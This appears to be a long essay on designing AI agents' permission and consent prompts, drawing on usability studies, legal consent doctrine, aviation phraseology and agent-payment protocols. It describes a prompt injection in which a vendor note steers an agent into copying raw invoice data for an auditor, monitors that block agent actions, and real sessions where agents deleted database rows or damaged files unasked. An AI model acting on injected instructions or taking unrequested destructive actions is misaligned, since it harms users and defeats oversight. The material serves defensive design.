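Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording made users less likely to agree, although social psychologists had found that politeness makes people more likely to agree to a request. Button texts that presented the decision as voluntary also made users less likely to agree. Böhme and Köpsell think that users had clicked through so many licence agreements that they blindly accepted anything that looked like one, and that polite wording made the dialog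 look less like a licence agreement. They think this outweighed a slight positive effect of politeness.

If that is right, a user can click "Accept" on an agent's first prompt out of a habit she learned from other programs. A designer also can't judge a prompt by how many people approve, because in this experiment people probably thought less about the versions that got more consent.

In 2011, Android phones listed the permissions an app requested, such as reading the user's contacts, on the last screen before installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 users, of whom 17.5% said they had looked at the list the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched people install an app. Of 24 participants, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of the ten who ignored it said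 they used to look at it. One participant stopped worrying about apps that requested her location after she saw how many did.

Reading the list wouldn't have helped most of these people much. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered three questions about what permissions meant. In the laboratory, 9 of 25 participants correctly answered whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge, no better than guessing. Many relied on the large category headings. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and people were almost as likely to think it let the app charge their credit card as to think it let the app make calls. Felt and colleagues recommended that Android describe risks instead of technical resources, and that it stop warning about permissions that could do little harm.

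The study also gives a reason to doubt people who say they check permissions carefully. In the survey, 57% claimed to have once rejected an app because of its permissions, but when the researchers asked for details in person, only 5 of 25 people could give any. The developers who told Salerno and colleagues that they read permission requests carefully may also be overstating how carefully they read.

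Browser warnings worked much better. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Firefox users continued past only 7.2% of warnings about malicious software and 9.1% of warnings about phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. The figures for Chrome were 23.2% and 18.0%. But Chrome users continued past 70.2% of warnings that the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, compared with 33.0% for Firefox.

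People probably took warnings about malicious software and phishing more seriously than identity warnings because the first two were nearly always right, whereas an identity warning often meant only that someone had configured a website badly. Accuracy doesn't explain why Chrome's identity warning did so much worse than Firefox's. The two differed in several ways, and Akhawe and Felt couldn't separate the effects. Firefox showed a picture of a policeman and put the word "untrusted" in the title. It also remembered a user's decision about a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Up to 15 points of the 37-point gap could come from important sites such as PayPal, where Chrome didn't let users continue and so recorded no decision.

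One obvious explanation turned out to be doubtful. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks to get past and Chrome's took one. With malicious software, though, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, and more people continued in Chrome. Of the people who made the first two clicks on Firefox's identity warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as they have to. An agent that follows "Allow?" with "Are you sure?" may therefore gain very little. (Typing a phrase takes a different kind of effort, so this result doesn't rule out typed confirmations.)

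Where the browser put the details mattered too. Chrome's identity warning named the specific problem with the site's certificate, its digital proof of identity, in the main text, and people reacted differently to different problems. They continued past 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate and 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common problem. They also decided faster about the most common problem, which fits habituation. Firefox put the details in a second window, where they made little difference. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of identity warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details". An agent's prompt should therefore show everything the principal needs to decide, without making her click for it.

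### A dangerous command among routine ones

An agent's permission prompts are more frequent and less alarming than browser warnings. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people review these prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The agent would not have run the command, but the tester didn't know that.

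Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier, which reviewed the same commands, blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

Anthropic's test gives only weak support for having people and software check commands together. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases the tester refused one that the classifier allowed. Those 6 were about 5% of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding the testers' reviews would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do much better, but Anthropic didn't test that.

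Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to explain a change it wanted users to accept. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for slightly favourable design to explain. The testers' situation is a bigger worry, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a disaster would not have harmed them, and they were presumably keen to finish. Developers protecting their own work might be more careful. But the testers also did this work for a living and knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The true catch rate for ordinary users could be well above or below 13.6%.

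The fall from 17% to 5% doesn't isolate the effect of habituation either. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with different people who saw it late. Testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, in which case they would make up more of the late group and account for some of the fall. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when each tester would see the command. Even so, about 83% of the people who saw it early approved it. Fatigue within the session therefore can't explain most of the failures, though these testers may already have been in the habit of approving prompts.

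The experiment also tested only one of a prompt's two purposes, which are to let people catch dangerous commands and to let them catch commands they didn't intend. Anyone who understood the planted command could see that it was dangerous, whatever the project's owner wanted, and the testers had no wishes about the code that a classifier could have misread. A programmer who reads "delete 4 remote branches" knows whether she meant the remote ones, and no classifier knows that. The experiment didn't measure how often people catch commands that misread their wishes.

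Anthropic's records of ordinary use show that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This might not be a sign of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the agent's commands were fine. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A more telling figure is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work.

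Many of those users probably reject plans because they want something done differently, and few plans are dangerous. The high rate still shows that people read some requests for approval. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, so the user can judge it without knowing what each command does. It also appears when she is waiting to see it, and she sees one plan where she might see forty commands.

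### Real sessions that went wrong

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

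These percentages depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose users ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 63 in each went seriously wrong. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. (These counts are invented, and Anthropic doesn't give the real ones.) The system could easily flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, for example if blocked commands triggered flags.

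Users also choose their mode, and they may choose it according to the task. In sessions with manual approval, some of the harmful commands may never have produced a prompt, since Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The comparison is compatible with auto mode being safer, but the experiment with the planted command is much better evidence.

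### Prompts that nobody could judge

The planted command was at least recognisable. Often the text of a prompt doesn't reveal what the command will do, and then even a careful reader can't answer properly. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. (In "YOLO mode", an agent acts without asking.)

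Zhong and colleagues count problems with the user's review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without reviewing each action, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. Six reports involved both problems.

In one of their examples, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex shows a prompt containing a whole script, which checks that the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. One option is "Yes, and don't ask again" for the editing command. The script is harmless, but a user who isn't a programmer would have trouble telling. If she picks "don't ask again" to save time, she gives lasting permission for a command that can also rewrite other files.

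Short commands can reveal even less. "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Someone who approves "cargo build", a standard way to compile a program, may also be approving a script that an attacker hid in one of the program's components. That script could copy the key she uses to log in to her company's servers. Reading the prompt carefully wouldn't help her, because it doesn't show the script.

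The reports can't show how often this happens, because people seldom post about a prompt that worked and are more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved a loss that was at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% were easy to fix.

### Showing what the action would do

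Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better display leads to better decisions about actions that look harmless until the user knows what the agent did earlier. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the user has no reason to refuse unless she knows what is in the file.

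Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four displays. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The fourth display, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the effect of the pending action.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
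|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a log of every step, in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Comparing the last two displays, the log and the ledger, isolates the benefit of organising the facts. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger probably helps, but the study is too small to rule out that it has no effect. Volunteers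 were somewhat faster with the ledger than with the log.

Better displays also made people refuse more legitimate requests, which matters more than the table suggests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. At the rates in the study, people with the short description would stop between four and five of the harmful requests and refuse about 82 good ones. With the ledger, they would stop between seven and eight and refuse about 140. That is about 19 more good requests refused for each additional harmful one stopped. In practice, people who rarely saw a harmful request would probably refuse less of everything, so both the benefit and the drawback would shrink. The difference in legitimate approvals is only seven requests out of 120, which could easily be due to chance.

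The volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests even with the worst display, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, because the volunteers were more attentive. Their only task was to review requests, and after a few they must have noticed that many were bad. The 75.8% catch rate with the ledger, cited earlier as an example of a prompt that works, is therefore what a good display can achieve when people are looking for harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when harmful requests are rare.

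Their ledger follows four principles, which are easiest to see in a single prompt. A conventional request in the invoice example might read "Send report.csv to the auditor?" Redrawn, it could look like this:

> Your instruction: "Send the external auditor summary totals only."  
> Action: email report.csv to the auditor.  
> Effect: the auditor would receive raw invoice rows, which the agent copied into report.csv.  
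> Evidence: step 3 (selected raw rows) and step 4 (wrote report.csv). You can open either step to check.  
> Undo: not possible after the agent sends the email.

The first line repeats the user's own words so that she can compare the action with her request without relying on memory. If the agent paraphrased the instruction as "send the auditor the invoice report", the conflict would no longer be visible.

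The second principle is to show the user the exact action, taken from a record the agent can't write to. An agent misled by a hidden instruction will describe its own work misleadingly, perhaps unintentionally. If the file or the recipient changes after the user clicks "Allow", the software has to check again.

The effect line connects the email with what the agent did several steps earlier. A complete log contains the same facts, but she would have to find the two relevant entries among a dozen and work out how they relate. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, though, the one-sentence effect line didn't reduce approvals of harmful requests. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing such a chain as a diagram or step by step.

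Finally, she can check each claim. If the record is incomplete, the prompt should show the gap instead of implying that nothing is missing. Otherwise, a user who trusts a confident summary may make worse decisions than one who has no summary. The study included no incorrect summaries, so it didn't test this. Hardly anyone opened the extra details in browser warnings, so I expect few users to open step 3, but the links are still useful to someone who already has a doubt.

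The last line, which isn't part of the ledger, follows a suggestion by Salerno and colleagues that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action. It helps a hurried reader decide quickly which prompts to spend time on. It also states a consequence instead of a technical permission, as Felt and colleagues asked Android to do.

Hossain and colleagues' ledger described an action's effect but deliberately didn't say that it broke the user's instruction, because a verdict would have given the volunteers who saw the ledger more information than the others had. A commercial agent's software should state the conflict plainly if it has found one. Yan had a related concern when writing the prompts for the experiment on permission rules, and described each action without recommending approval. Encouraging users to approve an action isn't useful in the way that warning them about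 a conflict is.

### How many prompts a person can usefully answer

None of these studies establishes how many prompts are too many, but the reading times give a rough limit. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts take 28 minutes and 200 take almost two hours. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. A user willing to spend five minutes a day on her agent's questions can properly read about nine. That seems a sensible starting point for a designer, who should then plant a few harmless test requests to see whether people still notice them. It is only a starting point, because none of these studies tested whether attention recovers when prompts become rarer.

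Akhawe and Felt advise designers to work out how many warnings a system will produce before they release it. If an agent now asks 200 questions a day, a limit of nine leaves more than 95% of them to other safeguards. Designers can drop many of these questions, such as requests to read a project's own files. They can move others into the plan, which users evidently read. If the agent can already identify the four remote branches it would delete, it can list them there, and the user can strike one out before work begins. The plan can't cover actions that turn out to be needed an hour into the work.

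An automated check is better when the danger doesn't depend on what the user wants. Very few people want an agent to wipe their home directory or publish their passwords, so asking them adds little, and software doesn't get tired. In a separate test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues had a monitor trace where the contents of each file came from. It blocked any action it classified as breaking the user's instruction, and any it couldn't assess. Harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on one agent, and from 58 to 7 on another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Both agents ran on small models, and the monitor had a complete record of their actions, which real products may not have. When part of the record was missing, blocking actions the monitor couldn't assess cut completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%.

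Automated checks are weaker when the request is unclear. Yan cites AmPermBench, a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests, on which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The user has the missing information in these cases, so asking her is more useful than adding another classifier. Hossain and colleagues would similarly send a person the cases their monitor can't assess, with a description of what is missing.

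For changes to files, an undo is often better than either. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can run a command, see which files it changed, and undo the changes if something looks wrong. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end. The system asks beforehand only about actions that it can't reverse or that reach outside the project, such as reading a login key.

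They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command also did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documents. Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight of them. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, a script for releasing software also deleted the source code, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The original files were still safe because the user hadn't accepted the changes. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers from the user per task with the system and 0.9 without it, and the success rate was about the same.

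It is unclear how many users would have caught those three at the end. Zhong and colleagues used a program in place of a user, and their damaged projects had at most 41 lines of code. In a project with thousands of changed lines, people might accept the final review without reading it. But they would have one screen to read instead of forty, and the prompt could list deleted files first.

A file system can't take back an email or a payment, but some services can delay them. An agent could hold an email in an outbox for ten minutes, for example, so that the user can stop it. Such a delay reduces the harm of a wrong guess, but the user's silence isn't consent. YoloFS avoids this problem for files because changes become permanent only when the user accepts them.

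The remaining questions for the principal are about actions that are hard to reverse and that are right or wrong depending on what she wants. The agent should also ask her about some actions that are too important to leave to software. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

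## Choosing the words that count as consent

Suppose the agent asks to delete a remote branch and the programmer types "fine". The agent needs a rule for whether that is enough. Contract law has similar rules, which Ayres (2012) named "altering rules" in *Regulating Opt-Out*. A default rule fixes what happens if the parties say nothing, and an altering rule sets the necessary and sufficient conditions for getting a different result. For the agent, the default is that the branch stays on the server, and the altering rule determines what the programmer must say or do before the agent may delete it.

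### When set words help and when they trap people

One of Ayres's examples comes from American sales law. A merchant who sells goods normally makes an unstated promise that they are fit for ordinary use, called the implied warranty of merchantability. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller who wants to exclude this warranty by contract has to mention the word "merchantability". A court then doesn't have to decide whether "we can't promise anything about this mower" was enough to exclude it.

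The word "merchantability" helps judges more than buyers, few of whom know what it means. The same section also lets a seller exclude the warranty by selling goods "with all faults", which an ordinary buyer can understand. Ayres separates mistakes by the judge from mistakes by the party who didn't draft the contract, and a set word can reduce the first kind without reducing the second. If an agent made users type "purge refs", the software would never misread it, but many users wouldn't know what they had agreed to.

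Set words also block people who don't know them. Ayres and his son repeatedly told a waiter at a Thai restaurant that they wanted very spicy food, and got a dish that the waiter later rated a three on a scale of four or five. The waiter refused to tell Ayres what to say next time. He has since had better luck with "phet maak", Thai for "very spicy". The restaurant seemed to require more words from non-Asian customers than from Asian ones, presumably because some people who order spicy food regret it. An agent could reasonably ask more of someone who has never deleted a branch, but it should always show the words it requires.

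Lawmakers sometimes deliberately make it harder to consent to a contract term that harms outsiders or the parties themselves, but not badly enough to justify a ban. Ayres calls the result a "sticky default". An agent could similarly make it harder to delete a shared branch by requiring a written reason and an hour's wait. A designer should judge such a deterrent by whether it stops the deletions that colleagues would object to.

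People can also agree to change the altering rule itself. Cotton traders who have signed up to the Southern Mill Rules can write "for prompt shipment" to mean within fourteen business days of the sale. Similarly, a user might want "nuke it" to count as permission to delete. This does little harm if she chooses the phrase in her settings. But if a message in the conversation can change which words count as permission, an attacker who slips text into the conversation can change them too.

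Klass (2012), in *Interpretation and Construction in Altering Rules*, replied that Ayres had covered only one kind of altering rule. Ayres writes mainly about what Klass calls "juristic" rules, which tell people what to do to get the legal result they want. What Klass calls "hermeneutic" rules start from what people meant in ordinary terms, such as whether a remark was an offer or a joke, and attach a legal effect to that meaning. An agent follows a juristic rule when it demands a formula and a hermeneutic rule when it infers intent.

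Many legal rules combine a set form with interpretation. A seal can make a promise binding, but a court still has to read the document to find out what was promised. Similarly, a user who types "yes, delete the old ones" satisfies a rule that requires a typed yes, but the agent still has to guess which branches are old. If the required wording doesn't name the target of the action, the agent has to infer the hardest part.

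A juristic rule doesn't have to prescribe exact words. Klass cites the Model Written Obligations Act of 1925, which would enforce a signed promise even without a bargain if the writing stated, "in any form of language", that the signer intended to be legally bound. An agent could likewise accept any express grant that names the branch, which would trap fewer people than requiring exact words. The agent would still have to interpret what the user wrote, but only to look for one specific intention.

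A good test for a consent formula is whether a user would ever type the words for some other reason. "Yes", "ok" and "go ahead" fail because people often type them just to keep a conversation moving. The test draws on Klass's explanation of why formalities work, which is that an act such as writing "L.S." on a contract has no other meaning, so anyone who does it must be aiming at the legal effect. That explanation is too confident about signers who don't know what "L.S." stands for.

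### Making people type the important words

Typing takes more effort than clicking, and experiments suggest this effort can make people pay more attention. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid people online to review three games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's site, where 2,277 people saw what looked like a Windows message offering to install a Microsoft plug-in. The publisher was "Microsoft Corporation" in some versions and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" in others.

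With an ordinary window, 63% of people installed the genuine software and 61% installed the suspicious software, so the odd spelling of the publisher's name made almost no difference. When people had to retype the name first, 32% installed the suspicious software, while 60% still installed the genuine software. With a small pop-up that only asked people to look at the name, 55% installed the suspicious software.

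A second experiment was less encouraging. A game asked either for access to every file on the computer or for permission to store a cookie. Making people retype the permission cut approvals of the dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but it also cut approvals of the harmless one from 57% to 23%. Among participants who had to wait before approving, a ten-second wait produced fewer approvals than a five-second one, but the drop was about as large for the harmless request as for the dangerous one. The typing and waiting groups had only about 30 people each, so these figures are rough. Still, they count against using delay alone to make consent laborious, because waiting seems to put people off both harmless and dangerous requests.

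Everyone in those experiments saw the window once. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by having people press "Yes" to dismiss a long series of pop-up windows. A status line in each window counted the windows dismissed so far. After one, three or twenty windows (or 150 seconds, for a fourth group), the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish the study early. Some participants could press "Yes" at once. Others first had to wait for an animation, drag the mouse across the status line, or retype it. Bravo-Lillo's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2014), gives the counts for the 2,567 people who finished. The table shows how many pressed "No" at the first opportunity.

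| Before pressing "Yes" | After 1 window | After 3 | After 20 | Median time on the 20th window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 40% | 21% | 1.2 seconds |
| Wait for an animation | 83% | 80% | 60% | 6.8 seconds |
| Swipe across the line | 58% | 54% | 55% | 3.9 seconds |
| Retype the line | 71% | 76% | 87% | 12.9 seconds |

When participants could dismiss the windows without doing anything first, only 7% noticed after 150 seconds, by which time the typical participant had dismissed 192 windows. Making them wait helped a lot at first, but the benefit faded. The benefit of swiping held steady, and the benefit of typing grew.

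Bravo-Lillo suggests that people grew tired of the task and became keener to end it, and retyping was the most tedious version, so the improvement probably has little to do with typing itself. A user approving a deletion has the opposite incentive, since the careful answer delays her work. The status line was also different every time, with the count written out in words, so nobody could retype it from memory. People could type a fixed phrase such as "I confirm" from memory, and these results don't show that it would resist habituation.

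The result for swiping is also less secure than the table suggests. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with the original software but without the typing condition. Swiping again worked better than doing nothing, but the share who noticed fell from 55% after one window to 37% after twenty. In a second version, participants who accepted a message from an unknown sender lost a bonus of up to 50 cents. In that version, twenty practice windows raised the rate of wrong answers by about 16 percentage points in the ordinary design, and swiping prevented nearly all of that increase. The bonus reduced wrong answers by 12 to 14 points, which suggests that people with something to lose read more carefully than most laboratory participants do.

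GitHub, the code-hosting service, makes users type a repository's name before they delete it, and cloud providers have similar safeguards. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on this practice. The closest evidence comes from software installation and a deliberately pointless task, and it supports having users type a name that changes with each request. If those results applied to deletions, typing would take about 12 seconds longer than clicking, which is 20 cents of a user's time at $60 an hour, and would catch 66 more of every hundred mistakes. If the agent were wrong once in a hundred requests, typing would pay for itself once a wrong deletion cost about $30.

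That estimate is generous, because typing a name only helps people catch mistakes they can see in the name. Someone who meant to delete "billing-test" has a good chance of noticing that she is typing "billing-live", but someone who wrongly believes that "billing-old" is empty will type it without hesitation.

The typed request should also look different from everything else on the screen. *The Fog of Warnings* found that habituation to a frequent, ordinary notification carried over to a security warning that people saw only once.

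### Reserving a word for one purpose

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The two aircraft collided, and 583 people died. Fog hid both from the control tower, so the controllers and both crews depended on the radio.

A departing crew needs two separate permissions, one for the route it will fly and one to take off. According to the transcript in *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, the KLM co-pilot told the tower that the plane was "ready for takeoff" and waiting for its clearance. The controller replied "cleared to the Papa beacon" and included a right turn "after takeoff". His reply gave permission only for the route, but it contained the word "takeoff".

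The co-pilot read the route back correctly and added, "we're now at takeoff". The captain was already releasing the brakes. The controller took the phrase to mean that the plane was in position and waiting, and answered, "Okay". About two seconds later he went on, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you". At the same moment the Pan Am crew, who were also uneasy, radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard a shrill noise that made both hard to follow. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower's recording together, hardly any of them understood that the KLM plane was taking off.

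The read-back didn't help because the co-pilot had every detail of the route right. Repeating an instruction is a good way to catch a wrong number, but it only shows that the listener heard the words. Both sides can still have different ideas of what the words permit, as they can when an agent repeats "clean up old branches, understood".

Bad wording was only part of the cause. Spain's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) mainly blamed the captain, who took off without clearance and kept going after his flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am plane was out of the way. The report listed "inadequate language" as a contributing factor. It also called the controller's "O.K." incorrect but irrelevant, because the plane had started rolling about six and a half seconds earlier.

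The investigators nevertheless recommended using standard phrases for all normal radio messages and keeping "take-off" out of route clearances, according to the accident summary *B742 / B741, Tenerife Canary Islands Spain, 1977*. Under today's international phraseology, controllers say "take-off" only to give that clearance or to cancel it. At other times, they and the pilots say "departure" or "airborne". A pilot who hasn't heard "cleared for take-off" therefore knows he doesn't have permission, however encouraging the rest of the conversation sounds.

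The restriction applies to the controller as well as the pilot, which designers of agents could easily miss. If "delete remote" is the phrase that counts as consent, the agent shouldn't use it in plans, summaries or casual questions, where it can write "tidy" or "remove" instead. Otherwise the user will get used to seeing the phrase when no deletion is being approved, and may repeat it while only discussing a plan.

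### Why leaving a box ticked is not consent

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets standards for consent without prescribing any words. Ordinary consent requires a statement or a clear affirmative action. For some purposes, such as using someone's health records, a company that relies on consent needs "explicit" consent.

The GDPR doesn't define "explicit". In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, interprets it as an express statement of consent. A signed document, an email or a completed online form will do. The Board also suggests a two-step method: the person replies "I agree" to an email, then confirms through a link or a code sent by text message. The requirement of an express statement is close to the rule in the Model Written Obligations Act, since the person has to state the agreement but can choose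 the words.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with the lower standard in *Planet49* (2019). A German company's entry form for an online prize draw had a pre-ticked box that let an advertising firm track the entrant with cookies. Anyone who objected had to untick it. The Court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because nobody could tell whether an entrant had agreed to the tracking, failed to read the text, or never noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the draw didn't count as consent to the cookies either, because consent has to be specific.

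That reasoning is about evidence, so it applies equally to a message such as "I'll delete these at 5 p.m. unless you object" and to plans with preselected options. If an agent lists four branches for deletion, all already selected, and the user presses "Start", she may have approved the plan without noticing the deletions. The agent should leave the branches unselected and let her select the ones she wants deleted.

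People can take an active step without reading what they are agreeing to. Many Europeans now click "Accept all" on cookie notices this way, which satisfies the requirement for an action but reveals little about what they want. A designer needs both an affirmative act and some reason to think that the user looked at the request.

### Tying consent to one transaction

A typed "yes" can drift away from the action it approved. If the agent changes the recipient of a payment after the user has answered, her "yes" looks exactly the same as before. European payment law deals with this through "dynamic linking". Under technical standards that have applied since September 2019, a customer who pays online normally has to see the amount and the payee, and the code that authenticates the payment has to be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. (There are exemptions, including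 one for some payments of €30 or less.)

If a customer approves a €60 payment to a bookshop and malicious software then changes the account number, the bank will reject her approval code because it belongs to the original payment. No one has to interpret whether her consent covered the new account. An agent's software can do the same for a deletion by linking the user's answer to the exact command and the current version of the branch.

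Payment protocols for AI agents extend this idea. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, relies on "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what the user authorised. When the user is present, the merchant fixes the items and the price, and the user signs that exact basket. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the same month, limits the agent's payment token to one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time.

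When a user will be away at the time of a purchase, such as concert tickets that go on sale at midnight, Google's protocol has her sign an "intent mandate" in advance, because there is no basket for her to sign yet. The mandate can list acceptable products or merchants, and it expires after a set time. It also includes a "prompt playback", the agent's restatement in ordinary language of what she asked for. A merchant that isn't sure its product fits her request can require her to come back and confirm.

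The signature on an intent mandate proves that nobody has altered the text, but the agent may still have to interpret it. If the mandate is for "two good seats at a sensible price", the agent can buy seats behind a pillar for £180 and produce a valid signature. As in Klass's mixed rule, the act is formal but its words need interpretation. "Two seats in the stalls for 14 June, at most £90 each including fees" leaves the agent far less to guess. The prompt playback has the same weakness as the read-back at Tenerife, so the mandate should include the user's original words next to the agent's version.

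### Correct words from a confused user

The most serious actions should require the user to consent in a set phrase, because a system that infers consent can wrongly treat a loose request or an earlier approval as covering them, as Anthropic's classifier did. If only a specific phrase counts as consent, neither is enough.

Even so, the phrase may not always be enough. Suppose a company is moving its orders to a new database. The programmer thinks the move is complete, and the agent asks whether to delete the old database, orders-eu. She types "delete orders-eu" correctly and adds, "glad nobody's using that any more". But the agent's logs show that customers placed forty orders through orders-eu in the past hour.

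She has used the right words about the right database, but she thinks she is consenting to remove a system nobody uses. The agent should tell her about the forty orders and wait. Roman law would have held a man to his formal promise in some cases like this, but the other party may have relied on the promise and would lose something if it failed. An agent has no such stake in the deletion. Before the agent acts, only she could benefit from having her words treated as final, and she would much rather be warned.

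Confused users aren't rare. In the 2013 installation experiment, 31 of the 96 people who had to retype the suspicious publisher's name did so and installed the software. Eight of them couldn't pick the name out of a list afterwards. The other 23 could, so they had read it and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had found that people who noticed the odd name often trusted their antivirus software to protect them. In the later experiment, 85 of the 419 people in the typing groups copied out the first instruction to press "No" and then pressed "Yes". Some of the 85 may have carried on because the task was fun, as one participant in an earlier round had, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

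Payment law doesn't treat consent in the correct form as conclusive either. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that someone used her card or app isn't necessarily enough to prove that she authorised it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of certain transfer scams up to £85,000, even though the victims approved the payments themselves.

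An agent could use this as an excuse to keep asking, and a user who has typed exactly what it requested will be rightly annoyed by another "Are you sure?". The agent should therefore hold back only if it can state a specific fact in one sentence, such as that customers are still using the database, the target has changed since the user answered, or the branch belongs to someone else. A vague feeling that deletion is dangerous isn't enough, because the formula already covers that risk.

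### A formula for a deletion and one for a payment

For one remote branch, the request could look like this:

> Delete the branch search-rewrite from the shared server?  
> It contains 14 changes, all yours, that exist nowhere else. You can't undo this.  
> To delete it, type: delete remote search-rewrite  
> Any other answer keeps it.

"Delete remote" appears only in requests like this one, so the user is unlikely to type it for another reason. The branch name changes each time, which stops her from typing the phrase out of habit, and the agent doesn't have to infer which branch she means. The software should block pasting, as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues did, but let people who can't type dictate the words. If anyone adds work to the branch before the deletion runs, her answer expires. Typing thirteen branch names would be tiresome, so she could instead tick each branch in a list that starts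 with none selected, then type "delete remote 13".

Consent to the payment needs different words, because the payee's name is often the least informative part. A criminal who sends a false invoice will put the real supplier's name on it and change the account number.

> Pay £1,240.00 to Northgate Timber, account ending 4471?  
> This is for invoice 2207. Your last three payments to Northgate went to a different account, ending 0938.  
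> To pay, type: pay 1240 to account 4471  
> Then approve the same amount and account in your bank's app.

Typing the last four digits draws her attention to the detail that has changed, and the second line explains why it matters. She can then ring Northgate on a number she already has. If the new account is genuine, her approval in the bank's app covers only a payment of £1,240 to that account.

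## Deciding what to do when the form was not followed exactly

Suppose the agent asks the programmer to type "delete remote search-rewrite" and she types "delete remote search rewrite", without the hyphen. Her intent is clear, but she hasn't typed the exact phrase. Courts have argued about small errors like this most often in cases about wills, where refusing to excuse a mistake can send a whole estate to the wrong people.

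### A will that two friends signed separately

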